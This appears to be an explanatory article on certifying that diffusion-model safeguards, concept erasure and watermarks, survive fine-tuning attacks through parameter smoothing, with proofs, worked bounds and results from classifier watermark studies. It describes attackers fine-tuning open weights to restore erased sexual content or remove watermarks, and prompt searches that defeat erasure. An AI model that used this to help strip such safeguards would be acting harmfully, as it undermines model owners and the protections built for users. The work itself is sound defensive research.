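# Certified robustness of diffusion models to fine-tuning attacks through parameter smoothing

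## Diffusion models, fine-tuning attacks and certificates

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and repeatedly denoising it with a trained network. The best-known ones generate images from a written prompt. Some, most notably Stable Diffusion, have open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that define the network, change them and run the modified model. Some companies instead offer hosted fine-tuning, where a customer uploads images and the provider trains the model further on its own servers without releasing the weights.

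Both arrangements are a problem for an owner who wants a behaviour built into the model to last. The owner may have removed the model's ability to generate sexual images, or added a watermark, a hidden behaviour that identifies a stolen copy. Further training changes the weights that produce these behaviours, so it can remove them.

Parameter smoothing proves that a behaviour survives changes to the model's weights, up to a certain size. A tester runs the model many times, adding fresh random noise to the weights each time, and takes the average, median or majority result. The noise makes two nearby sets of weights hard to tell apart, so a result averaged over it cannot differ much between them, and a formula gives the maximum difference. The idea comes from work on image classifiers and reached diffusion models only in 2026.

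### How a text-to-image diffusion model works

Training begins with the easy direction, which is ruining an image. Write the image as a list of numbers z₀. At each of T steps, shrink the numbers slightly and add a little Gaussian noise ε:

z_t = √α_t · z_{t−1} + √(1−α_t) · ε

Here α_t is a preset constant a little below 1. Because sums of Gaussian noise are again Gaussian, the first t steps collapse into one:

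z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε, where ᾱ_t = α₁ × α₂ × … × α_t

As t grows, ᾱ_t falls towards zero and noise replaces the image. The shortcut is useful in training because a single draw of noise gives a sample from any stage of the process.

The network learns to undo the damage. It receives the noisy z_t, the step number t and a numerical encoding x of the caption, and it has to guess the noise. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the training loss as

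L(θ) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, x, t)‖²

which is the average squared error of the guess ε_θ over images, captions, steps and noise draws. The symbol θ stands for all the network's weights in one long list. Nothing in the loss mentions nudity or Van Gogh. The model can draw these things because that helped it predict the noise on its training pictures.

To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise z_T and works back. In the standard version, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, set out alongside their own method, each step is

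z_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [ z_t − (1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(z_t, x, t) ] + fresh noise

At each step, the sampler subtracts part of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and adds a smaller amount of new noise. Every step uses the same weights, so the effects of a small change to them can compound. This makes it very hard to calculate directly how the final image depends on θ. Smoothing avoids this calculation by treating the whole loop as a black box that takes in weights and outputs an image.

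Stable Diffusion uses three networks. A text encoder turns the prompt into x. According to *stable diffusion v1 1*, the model card from CompVis, the research group behind the release, this encoder is the pretrained CLIP ViT-L/14, which stays fixed. The noise predictor is a UNet, a network that shrinks its input to a coarse grid and then expands it again, with attention layers through which the text influences the picture. An image decoder turns the finished z₀ into pixels. Working on the compressed z rather than on pixels reduces a 512 × 512 colour image from 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

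The first Stable Diffusion has about 860 million weights in its UNet and about 123 million in its text encoder. Most methods in this field alter the UNet. The parameter dimension d is the number of weights that a tester smooths and an attacker may change, so it is in the hundreds of millions if it includes the whole UNet.

### Fine-tuning as a change of weights

Fine-tuning resumes training on new data. Every fine-tuning method changes the weights from θ to θ + δ, where δ lists the change to each weight.

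Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Each training step shifts θ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on the new pictures, and δ is the sum of those shifts. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the form of the change. It freezes a weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and a rank of 4, this means training 8,000 numbers instead of a million, although BA generally still changes all million entries. LoRA limits the directions in which the weights can move, but not how far they move.

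DreamBooth teaches the model a particular subject from a few reference images. The main tests in *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong et al., 2026) used four pictures of a dog. DreamBooth mostly specifies what to train on, and people use it both with all weights free to change and with LoRA. Custom Diffusion, another common method, binds new concepts to words while changing only a small part of the network. An attacker can also choose δ without training, by rounding the weights, deleting some of them, or moving them straight along the direction that damages a watermark most.

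A guarantee that holds for every parameter change δ up to some size covers every dataset, learning rate and algorithm that stays within that size, including ones that nobody has invented yet. But it treats harmless changes, such as a hobbyist fine-tuning the model on pictures of a dog, the same as hostile edits of the same size.

### What the attacker is after

One aim of fine-tuning attacks is to restore content that the owner removed. Owners can block content outside the model by filtering prompts or checking finished images, and Stable Diffusion shipped with an image checker. But *OPSD-Erase* (2026) points out that anyone who downloads the model can delete the checker and run the sampler directly, which is why so much work focuses on editing the weights instead. This work, called concept erasure, changes a trained generator so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content, without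 retraining it from scratch.

Li and colleagues' own erasure method shows how such an edit can work. They train the network so that, when the prompt contains the unwanted concept c, its noise prediction matches the target

ε* = ε₀(∅) − λ · [ ε₀(c) − ε₀(∅) ]

where ε₀ is the original network's prediction and ∅ is an empty prompt. The bracket is the push that the word "gun", say, gives to the original network. The target pushes the opposite way with strength λ, so that asking for a gun steers the sampler away from guns. Other methods rewrite attention weights by a closed formula, or weaken the attention that the concept receives. None of this obliges the network to lose what it knew about guns, and Li and colleagues found that erased concepts partly came back even after fine-tuning on unrelated pictures.

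The other aim is to remove a watermark while keeping the image quality intact. Here too, the owner has to put the behaviour into the weights. *OpenMarkX* (2025) trains the watermark in before release because a user who controls the software can skip any watermarking step outside the model.

The owner of a watermarked model wants a watermark detector's score to stay high under every allowed δ, while the owner of a concept-erased model wants a concept detector's score to stay low. A bound on how far a smoothed score can move would help either owner, but it leaves open whether anyone can measure that score.

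### What a certificate states

A certificate is a proof that a specified property holds for every change in a given set, usually at a stated statistical confidence. To interpret one, a reader needs to know the property, the set of changes, the confidence, and who runs the test.

The certified property must be measurable. "The model is safe" becomes measurable only once someone specifies a detector, a threshold and a set of prompts, and the proof then applies to that detector on those prompts.

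The set of allowed changes is most often a ball, meaning all δ up to a certain size. The certified radius is the largest size for which the proof holds. Some limit is unavoidable. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) explains that, in the watermarking setting, an adversary with no limit could ignore the watermarked model and train a new one. The limit need not be a distance. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) define a certificate as a lower bound on the number of training updates an attacker needs before a harmful task's loss drops below a threshold. They distinguish a bound against one specified attack from a bound that holds for every attack in a family, and only the second is very informative when the attacker can choose the attack.

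A smoothed score is an average over infinitely many noise draws, but a tester can sample only finitely many, so a certificate holds only with a stated level of confidence. Mansi and colleagues' certificate, which concerns prompts rather than weights, illustrates how many samples this requires. By Hoeffding's inequality, it takes about 138,000 independent samples to be 99.9% confident that the true rate is at most 0.005 above the measured one, and about 12,300 for 99.6% confidence and a margin of 0.015. A 99% certificate means that the measuring procedure yields a false guarantee at most 1% of the time, not that 1% of attacks get through.

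*Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li et al., 2026) assumes that a trusted authority obtains a copy of the suspect model and checks it with information only the owner holds. Because the authority has the weights, it can add noise to them. An attacker generating forbidden images on their own computer will not add noise, so a proof about averages over noisy weights does not directly describe those images. Hosted fine-tuning falls between these cases because the customer supplies the training data, but the provider still has the weights afterwards and can add noise to them.

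Most defences have been tested against attacks but offer no certificate. *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025), for example, trains a diffusion model to be bad at relearning harmful concepts while keeping its ability on safe ones, and supports this with experiments. Such evidence can be good, but it depends heavily on how hard the testers tried to break the defence. Mansi and colleagues took three versions of SD-Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion, each with sexual content suppressed by a different method, and ran automated searches for prompts that brought it back. With 100 queries, the attacks failed against all three versions. With 10,000, they succeeded 8%, 60% and 65% of the time, and the success rates were still rising.

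Certificates can also mislead. In the same work, Mansi and colleagues bounded the rate at which an erased concept reappears when the prompt's encoding moves within a neighbourhood of the concept. In 4 of 36 comparisons, an ordinary attack succeeded more often than the certified bound. For artistic styles erased by a method called MACE, one attack succeeded 50.2% of the time, while the bound was 42.7%. These results don't refute the bound, because the attacks used odd, barely coherent prompts that may well lie outside the neighbourhood, and because the bound is on an average over that neighbourhood while an attacker looks for the worst point. But a reader who saw only "at most 42.7%, with 99% confidence" would have overestimated the model's safety.

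### Measuring the size of a change

Suppose a model has three weights and fine-tuning changes them by δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0.12). The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of squares: √(0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0.0144) = 0.13. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one weight, here 0.12. Both belong to one family, the ℓp norms:

‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^{1/p}

With p = 1, the norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.19. Raising p gives the largest change more weight. The norm is 0.1205 at p = 4 and approaches the ℓ∞ norm as p goes to infinity.

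The choice of norm makes little difference with three weights but a large one with 860 million. If every weight moves by 0.0001, the ℓ∞ norm of the change is 0.0001, but its ℓ2 norm is 0.0001 × √860,000,000, or about 2.9. A certified radius therefore means little without its norm and the number of weights, d.

The size of the weight change δ also doesn't predict its effect very well. Multiplying the query weights in an attention layer by 8 and dividing the matching key weights by 8 makes δ huge but leaves the layer's output unchanged. A far smaller δ in a well-chosen direction may destroy a watermark.

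### Smoothing the input instead of the weights

Randomized smoothing began as a defence for image classifiers, against attackers who alter pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference and the classifier changes its answer. Zhang and colleagues trace the first useful guarantees on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to Lecuyer and colleagues, who borrowed tools from differential privacy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter tightened the bound in 2019. Their recipe takes any classifier f and an image x, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the pixels many times over, and returns the class that f picks most often. If the winning class has probability at least p_A under the noise and the runner-up at most p_B, then no pixel change with ℓ2 norm below

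R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

can alter the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The proof never looks inside f, and nothing in it requires that the noisy object be an image. Putting the noise on θ instead of x gives parameter smoothing.

Early work on certified robustness used diffusion models as denoisers to help certify image classifiers, not to certify the diffusion models themselves. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, which keeps p_A low and the certified radius small. Salman and colleagues therefore put a denoiser in front of the classifier, and Carlini and colleagues then observed that pretrained diffusion models are very good denoisers. Smoothing noise of level σ corresponds to the step t at which (1−ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t = σ², so one rescales the noisy image, passes it to the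 network at that step, and classifies the denoised estimate. Zhang and colleagues added a second, smaller round of noise after the denoising and averaged the classifier's confidence over it. On ImageNet, this raised the share of images provably classified correctly under every pixel change of ℓ2 norm up to 1.5 from 36% to 53%.

In most papers that combine diffusion with certified robustness, the attacker alters an image, the diffusion model is part of the defence, and its weights stay fixed. A certified accuracy on ImageNet therefore gives no information about what Stable Diffusion will generate after an attacker fine-tunes it. Similarly, *MARCO* (2026) has a smoothing certificate for the watermark of a protein generator, but the proof covers changes to the finished protein structure, not to the generator.

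### What exists for changed weights

As of December 2026, the only published certificate for a diffusion model under weight changes appears to be for the watermark that Qi and colleagues built for Stable Diffusion v1.4. They describe it as the first of its kind for text-to-image models. Related results do not cover this case. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* deals with text generators and relies on assumptions about what an attacker can do without degrading the model. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyses how to make a model hard to fine-tune on harmful tasks, but its theory is for linear models. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) claims provable erasure, but its theorems concern prompts given to a model that has reached an idealised end of training and do not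 include a weight change δ.

For harmful content, there seems to be no certificate against changes to a model's weights. Li and colleagues, who work on making erasure last, list it as an open problem that no method that erases by editing weights, including their own, has a general guarantee against deliberate relearning.

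## How noise on the weights gives a bound

The certificate for Stable Diffusion's watermark rests on an inequality about Gaussian noise, which has a short proof.

Let s(θ) be a score between 0 and 1 that some test assigns to a model with weights θ. It could be the share of 500 fixed prompts on which a detector finds the watermark, or the share on which a nudity classifier fires. The smoothed score is the average of s over noisy copies of the model:

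S(θ) = E[ s(θ + ε) ], where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Under N(0, σ²I), each weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The tester knows S(θ), assumes a limit on the length ‖δ‖₂ of the attacker's change, and wants to know how low or high S(θ + δ) could be.

There is no useful bound on how fast the plain score s can change, because s can drop from 1 to 0 over a tiny step. The smoothed score S(θ) is the integral, over all weight settings z, of s(z) times the density at z of Gaussian noise centred at θ. Moving θ shifts the density but leaves the values s(z) unchanged, so the density limits how fast S can change, however jagged s is. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes this as transferring the derivative from the network to the Gaussian density.

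### The proof

Write X = θ + ε for a noisy copy of the original model and Y = θ + δ + ε for a noisy copy of the attacked one. Both are Gaussian clouds of the same shape, with centres a distance ‖δ‖₂ apart. At any weight setting z, the ratio of their densities is

μ_Y(z) / μ_X(z) = exp( δ·(z − θ)/σ² − ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²) )

Only z's displacement from θ in the direction of δ matters here, because the components in the hundreds of millions of other directions cancel.

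Now suppose S(θ) = p, and look for the worst possible score: one that averages p over X and as little as possible over Y. It should be high where Y rarely lands compared with X, which is on the side facing away from δ. So let A be the set of all z with

δ·(z − θ) ≤ σ‖δ‖₂ Φ⁻¹(p)

and let the worst-case score be 1 inside A and 0 outside. For X, the quantity δ·(X − θ)/(σ‖δ‖₂) is a standard normal variable, so X lands in A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) = p, as required. For Y, the same quantity is a standard normal variable shifted up by ‖δ‖₂/σ, so Y lands in A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

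It remains to show that no other score does worse. Let t be the density ratio on the boundary of A, and let 1_A be 1 inside A and 0 outside. Then for any score s with average p over X,

S(θ + δ) − P(Y in A) = ∫ (s − 1_A) · (μ_Y/μ_X) · μ_X dz ≥ t · ∫ (s − 1_A) · μ_X dz = t · (p − p) = 0

The inequality holds at every point. s − 1_A is at least zero outside A, where the ratio is above t, and at most zero inside A, where the ratio is at most t. Replacing the ratio with t therefore never increases the integrand.

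This argument is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians have used since 1933 to find the best test for deciding which of two distributions a sample came from. Running it again with 1 − s in place of s gives an upper limit, and together they are

Φ( Φ⁻¹(S(θ)) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ) ≤ S(θ + δ) ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(S(θ)) + ‖δ‖₂/σ )

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the result for yes-or-no outputs and noise on images. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, extended it to any score between 0 and 1. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, proved it differently, by bounding how steeply the smoothed score can change. After Φ⁻¹ is applied, the smoothed score changes by at most one unit for every σ of distance.

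### What the proof leaves out

The argument does not depend on layers, attention or denoising steps, and requires only that the score lie between 0 and 1. The score may be random, since Cohen and colleagues state their theorem for "any deterministic or random function". This matters for diffusion models because their images vary from run to run. A tester can generate one image, run a detector on it, and use the yes-or-no result as the score.

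Because the bound assumes so little about the score, it has to allow for the half-space A, a score that falls from 1 to 0 across a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's δ. The bound is exact for that score. Cohen and colleagues used this to show that no better proof is possible from p alone, because beyond the certified radius some function always matches the measured probabilities and fails. Real networks are presumably not this extreme, so the bound is often pessimistic for them, though we don't know by how much.

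Knowing more about s can improve the guarantee. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) works through the case where s has a known limit on its rate of change. The half-space violates any such limit because it jumps, so it is no longer a possible worst case and the guarantee improves. Such a limit is hard to obtain. Cohen and colleagues note that global limits for expressive networks tend to be very loose, and that computing local ones exactly is intractable in general.

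The number of weights d does not appear in the inequality either, but it affects how large σ can be before the noisy model stops working.

### From a smoothed score to a radius

A watermark with a smoothed score of 0.99 has Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33, so an attacker who moves the weights by a distance of σ cannot lower the score below Φ(1.33), or about 0.91. The guaranteed score falls to Φ(0.33), about 0.63, at 2σ and to 0.25 at 3σ. For erased content, the calculation gives an upper bound instead. If 1% of images from the noised model contain the erased concept, at most 9% do after a change of length σ, and at most 37% after 2σ.

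To obtain a certified radius, the tester chooses the lowest acceptable smoothed score τ and solves for the distance:

R = σ · [ Φ⁻¹(S(θ)) − Φ⁻¹(τ) ]

With S(θ) = 0.99, the radius is 2.33σ if the score must stay above τ = 0.5 and 1.04σ if it must stay above τ = 0.9.

People sometimes use a simpler bound instead. Chen and colleagues give both, and call them the weak and strong laws of randomized smoothing. Under the weak law, S changes by at most ‖δ‖₂/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4 for each σ of distance, whatever its starting value. If S starts at 0.99, this guarantees only 0.59 at a distance of σ. The strong bound is better because a smoothed score near 1 cannot fall steeply at first. If nearly every noisy copy passes, the failures must lie in the thin tail of the noise distribution.

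This suggests enlarging R either by raising σ, which helps only while the noisy copies still pass the test, or by training the model so that its noisy copies pass more often. Salman and colleagues used the second method for image classifiers, training them on attacks against the smoothed model. At an ℓ2 radius of about 0.5, the share of ImageNet images they could certify as correctly classified rose from 49% to 56%, with the same certification procedure.

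A certificate is also useful only if a high smoothed score is informative, which the proof does not establish. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a classifier that favours the same class with the same probability for every input. It is certified on every input but useless. Similarly, a watermark detector that finds a watermark in every image gives every model S = 1 and an infinite certified radius. The owner of a watermarked model therefore has to show separately that unrelated models score low.

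### From scores to images

The guarantee so far covers only one number, but a generator outputs images, and its owner might want a guarantee about the images as a whole.

Let B be any set of images, such as all images containing a gun, and let s_B(θ) be the probability that the model with weights θ generates an image in B. This is a score between 0 and 1, so the inequality applies to it. If whoever runs the model draws fresh weight noise for every image, S_B(θ) is the probability that an image from this noised generator lies in B. The same reasoning works for every B at once, so all that remains is to find the starting probability from which S_B can move furthest. By symmetry this is Φ(−‖δ‖₂/2σ), from which it can rise to Φ(‖δ‖₂/2σ). The largest possible shift is

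TV ≤ 2Φ(‖δ‖₂/2σ) − 1

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two generators can give to any event. The right-hand side is also the total variation distance between the two clouds of noisy weights. The result is thus a case of the data-processing inequality, by which putting two random inputs through the same procedure cannot make them easier to tell apart. Here the procedure is the whole sampler, from noisy weights to finished picture.

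| Length of the weight change | A smoothed score of 0.99 stays above | The same, using the weak bound | The probability of any event moves by at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 0.987 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.5σ | 0.966 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| σ | 0.908 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| 2σ | 0.628 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| 3σ | 0.250 | no guarantee | 0.87 |

An attack that moves the weights by a distance of 0.1σ barely changes what the noised generator does, whatever one measures. At a distance of σ the bound is already weak, because it allows something that appears in 31% of images before the attack to appear in 69% of them afterward.

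The last column gives the bound for a single image. If the operator draws fresh noise for each of k images, the attacker's change shifts all k draws, and the combined shift has length √k · ‖δ‖₂. A set of 100 images with ‖δ‖₂ = 0.1σ therefore has the same bound as one image with ‖δ‖₂ = σ, which is 0.38. If the operator draws the noise once for the whole set, the bound for the set stays at 0.04, but all 100 images then come from the same noisy copy of the model and may all be bad if that copy is bad.

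The total variation bound is loose because it has to hold for the least favourable event. A tester who names an event in advance and measures its probability can use the bound in the first column, which is much stronger for events that are nearly certain or very rare. The tester can't take the most common output of the noisy copies, as with an image classifier, because no two copies generate the same array of pixels. Averaging the pixels doesn't work either, because the average of a thousand different images of dogs is a blur.

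A useful certificate for a generator therefore needs a scoring function, which takes an image and returns a number or a label. Qi and colleagues use a private classifier that sorts generated images into cats and dogs. They certify how often the classifier returns the label that the owner trained the generator to elicit, so the guarantee covers only that classifier's labels.

### Averages, medians and votes

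The tester also has to decide how to combine the scores of the noisy copies. The mean, S(θ), is the natural choice for a rate, such as the share of images that contain nudity. Its weakness shows when the score has a wide range. If s lies between l and u instead of 0 and 1, one has to rescale it, and the guarantee becomes

S(θ + δ) ≥ l + (u − l) · Φ( Φ⁻¹((S(θ) − l)/(u − l)) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

The bound is nearly useless when u − l is large compared with the usual spread of scores, and there is no bound when the range is infinite. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) had this problem in *Detection as Regression* when they tried to certify the coordinates of the boxes that an object detector draws around things in an image, and they addressed it by taking the median.

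The proof for the median reuses the one for the mean. For any level Λ, a noisy copy either scores below Λ or does not, so the earlier inequality limits how far the probability of scoring below Λ can move. If the attacker changes the weights by less than r · σ, the median score of the attacked model lies between the Φ(−r) and Φ(r) quantiles of the original model's scores. These are the 16th and 84th percentiles for r = 1, and the 2nd and 98th for r = 2. In practice, a tester scores many noisy copies, sorts the results and reads off a low percentile, allowing for sampling error. Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) applied this to the weights of image classifiers in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, using 10,000 noisy copies.

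A median does not require the score to have a bounded range, and a few extreme values barely change it. This insensitivity is also a drawback for safety properties, because if 45% of the noisy copies generate forbidden images on every prompt and the rest never do, the median rate of forbidden images is zero.

A majority vote suits cases where the answer is a label, and its radius comes from the same formula as for image classifiers, with σ now measuring the noise on the weights. The certificate covers which label wins, but not by how much. For a yes-or-no score, the vote and the median are both "yes" when the mean is above 0.5, so the three methods nearly coincide. The choice between them matters more when the acceptable level is far from one half. Ownership of a watermark is a yes-or-no question, so a vote can settle it. But a model that generates a forbidden image 40% of the time would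 pass a majority vote on safety, so harmful content calls for a mean and a strict threshold.

Qi and colleagues use a refinement that falls between the mean and the percentile. They measure how often the score of a noisy copy exceeds each of several levels s₁ < s₂ < … < s_m, apply the Gaussian bound to each of these probabilities, and add the results. With P_j the probability of reaching level s_j, and s₀ = 0, the mean score after the attack is at least

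Σ (s_j − s_{j−1}) · Φ( Φ⁻¹(P_j) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

Using score levels can give a much better bound than using the mean alone. Suppose 99.9% of the noisy copies score at least 0.9, and the average is also about 0.9. At a distance of σ, the ordinary bound on the mean gives 0.61, while the single level s₁ = 0.9 gives 0.9 × Φ(3.09 − 1), or 0.88. The ordinary bound is lower because a mean of 0.9 is consistent with one copy in ten scoring 0 and the rest scoring 1, which measuring the levels rules out. But each noisy copy needs its own score, which for a generator means generating many images from each copy.

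### How many noisy copies

The tester estimates S(θ) from n noisy copies and puts a lower confidence limit for S(θ) into the formula. This limit is chosen so that the certificate is wrong with probability at most α.

This puts a ceiling on the radius even for a perfect model. Suppose each copy either passes or fails, and all n pass. If the true pass rate were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ. A rate below α^(1/n) would make the observed result less likely than α, so the lower confidence limit is α^(1/n). With a threshold of one half, the largest radius anyone can certify is

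R_max = σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

For α = 0.001, ten perfect copies give a radius of 0.003σ, which is almost zero. A hundred give 1.50σ, a thousand give 2.46σ, and 100,000 give 3.81σ. A million copies take a thousand times as much computation as a thousand copies but raise the limit only to about 4.35σ. A stricter threshold lowers the limit by a fixed amount. If the score has to stay above 0.9, the limits for 1,000 and 100,000 copies are 1.18σ and 2.53σ. Median smoothing has the same limit, because even the lowest of n sorted scores can bound only percentiles that are not too extreme.

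Scores that can take any value between 0 and 1 require a cruder correction. Levine and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which for a single score means subtracting √(ln(1/α)/2n) from the measured average. At n = 1,000 and α = 0.001 this is 0.059, so even a perfect average certifies only about 1.6σ. They were certifying maps of the pixels that matter most to a classifier, where the customary 50 noisy samples gave an error margin of 0.395, and they had to use 8,192. Someone testing a generator can avoid much of this loss by generating one image per noisy copy and recording a yes or no from the detector. The average of these answers still estimates S(θ), and the tighter limit for pass-or-fail data applies.

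Cohen and colleagues also use one set of 100 samples to guess which label the classifier returns most often under noise, and a separate set of 100,000 to estimate how often that label appears. Tests of a generator need the same separation. If a tester tries several detectors or noise levels and reports the best result from the same samples, the stated confidence no longer holds.

Certification time depends on how long each sample takes. Cohen and colleagues certified one ImageNet image with 100,000 samples in 110 seconds, because each sample was a single pass through a classifier. For a diffusion model, each sample is an image that takes tens of passes through the UNet. If an image takes two seconds, generating one image from each of 1,000 noisy copies takes 33 minutes, and from each of 100,000 copies a little over two days. Generating 100 images from each of 10,000 copies takes 23 days.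 These times are for one processor, and the work divides easily among many. But noise on the weights is harder to batch than noise on the pixels. A classifier can process many noisy images together with one set of weights, whereas here every copy needs fresh noise on up to 860 million weights before it can generate an image.

The owner of a generator certifies one set of weights once for each score, whereas an image classifier needs a new certificate for every input. A few days of computing is little compared with what it takes to train the model.

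Some certification methods for classifiers need less computation. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) reduced the number of passes per image from 1,950 to one by calibrating a simple substitute test on a sample of typical images. The share of ImageNet images they could certify fell from 70% to 56%, and the guarantee held on average over future images rather than for each one. This approach seems hard to transfer to weights, because the calibration would need a representative sample of models and the owner has only one model to protect.

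Sampling error also affects tests of the attacked model, because the certificate applies to the true average S(θ + δ), which the tester again has to estimate. An attacker who stops just inside the certified radius may leave the vote too close to a tie for a modest number of samples to settle. Where this is a concern, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a margin above one half.

### The noised model and the plain one

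If someone runs a fine-tuned model without adding noise, they get s(θ + δ), the score at a single set of weights, and the inequality does not bound that score.

The smoothed score and the plain model can disagree. Suppose a watermark is present for every setting of the weights except inside a tiny ball around θ + δ. Random noise almost never lands in the ball, so the smoothed score is practically 1 everywhere and the certificate is correct. But an attacker with access to the weights can search for the ball and move to its centre, where the plain model has no watermark. If the watermark were instead present everywhere on one side of a plane in weight space and absent on the other, smoothing would not change the verdict, because Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a two-class linear classifier returns the same classifier. Diffusion models are somewhere between these two cases, and the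 proof does not show where.

The loss from an attack on a plain model has three parts:

s(θ) − s(θ + δ) = [ s(θ) − S(θ) ] + [ S(θ) − S(θ + δ) ] + [ S(θ + δ) − s(θ + δ) ]

The owner can measure the first part before release, and the Gaussian bound limits the second. The third is the difference between the noisy and plain versions of the fine-tuned model, which does not exist yet. Chen and colleagues split the loss in a similar way for language models, but they stop at the noisy version of the fine-tuned model, so they have only the first two parts. The third part disappears if whoever tests or runs the model adds the noise, but otherwise it has no bound. Bansal and colleagues state that their certificate holds only when smoothing is applied, although they found in experiments that noise during training often made the watermark last longer in the plain model too.

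Adding noise once also gives a weaker guarantee than averaging. Chen and colleagues suggest that a user can draw a single ε and run the model with that, and they report that one draw gives results comparable to many. Their supporting theorem needs a limit on how fast the plain score changes with the weights, which smoothing was meant to make unnecessary. Without that limit, a bound on the average guarantees little about a single draw. If the smoothed score after an attack is at least 0.91, as in the earlier example at a distance of σ, up to 18% of single noisy copies could still score below one half.

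## Certified watermarks for classifiers

Researchers first used parameter smoothing against fine-tuning on image classifiers, in 2022 and 2023. The main test network, ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights and classified thumbnail-sized images into ten or a hundred classes. The later certificate for Stable Diffusion builds on this work, which also measured how far fine-tuning moves a network's weights. Without that measurement, it is hard to tell whether a certified radius of 1 is large or small.

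Bansal and colleagues wanted a guarantee for classifier watermarks that no later attack could overturn, at least for small changes to the weights. At the time, one group would report that its watermark survived fine-tuning, and another would remove it with a better-tuned attack. They note that an earlier exact method had worked only on a network of 150 hidden neurons.

### Trigger sets

The watermark is a trigger set, a collection of images with labels that a classifier trained only on ordinary data would be very unlikely to give, such as photographs of dogs labelled "cat". The owner trains the network on these images along with the ordinary data. To check a suspect model, the owner runs the trigger images through it and measures the trigger accuracy, which is the share of images that receive the planted label.

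Bansal and colleagues tried three kinds of trigger image: ordinary pictures with text written over them, ordinary pictures with added noise, and pictures from an unrelated dataset, such as handwritten digits for a network that classifies photographs. They assume that independently trained models rarely give these images the planted labels.

The certified quantity is the median-smoothed trigger accuracy, the median over noisy copies of the model. Write h_q(θ) for the trigger accuracy at quantile q of the noisy copies, so that the median is h_0.5(θ). Corollary 3.2 in the paper is the median bound applied to this score:

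h_0.5(θ + δ) ≥ h_q(θ) with q = Φ(−ε/σ), whenever ‖δ‖₂ < ε

The right-hand side depends only on the owner's model, so the owner can compute the guarantee before release. Checking a suspect model later requires its weights. An owner who can see only the model's answers can still measure plain trigger accuracy, but without a guarantee.

### Training on noisy copies

An ordinary watermarked network loses its trigger behaviour under heavy weight noise, so the low percentiles are poor and the certificate is worthless. Algorithm 1 in the paper trains the network to keep the behaviour under noise. In each epoch, meaning one pass through the training data, it does the following:

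1. It trains on the ordinary images in the usual way, with no noise on the weights.
2. For each batch of trigger images, it goes through k noise levels that rise in equal steps to the maximum σ. At each level it draws t noisy copies of the network and computes the gradient of the trigger loss on each.
3. It averages all these gradients and uses the average to update the original, noise-free weights.

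The averaged gradient is

g = (1/kt) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇L_trigger(θ + G_ij), where G_ij ~ N(0, (iσ/k)² I)

Bansal and colleagues used k = 20, t = 100 and σ = 1. They raised the noise gradually because training became unstable when they applied the full amount directly. They also trained normally for the first five epochs, which recovered some of the accuracy lost to the noise. Embedding the watermark this way roughly doubled the training time.

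The algorithm uses noisy copies of the model only when training on the trigger images. It does not train them to classify ordinary images correctly, so they may be useless as classifiers. This is acceptable for a watermark, because a verifier makes the noisy copies for the test and then discards them, but it would be a problem for a company that wanted to serve the noisy model to customers.

### The certified radii

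The experiments used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The owner trained on half of the data and the attacker received the other half. Each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies. For trigger images with text written over them, the guaranteed trigger accuracy was:

| Dataset and noise level | Radius 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
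| MNIST, σ = 1 | 95% | 47% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 74% |

The other two kinds of trigger image gave similar figures.

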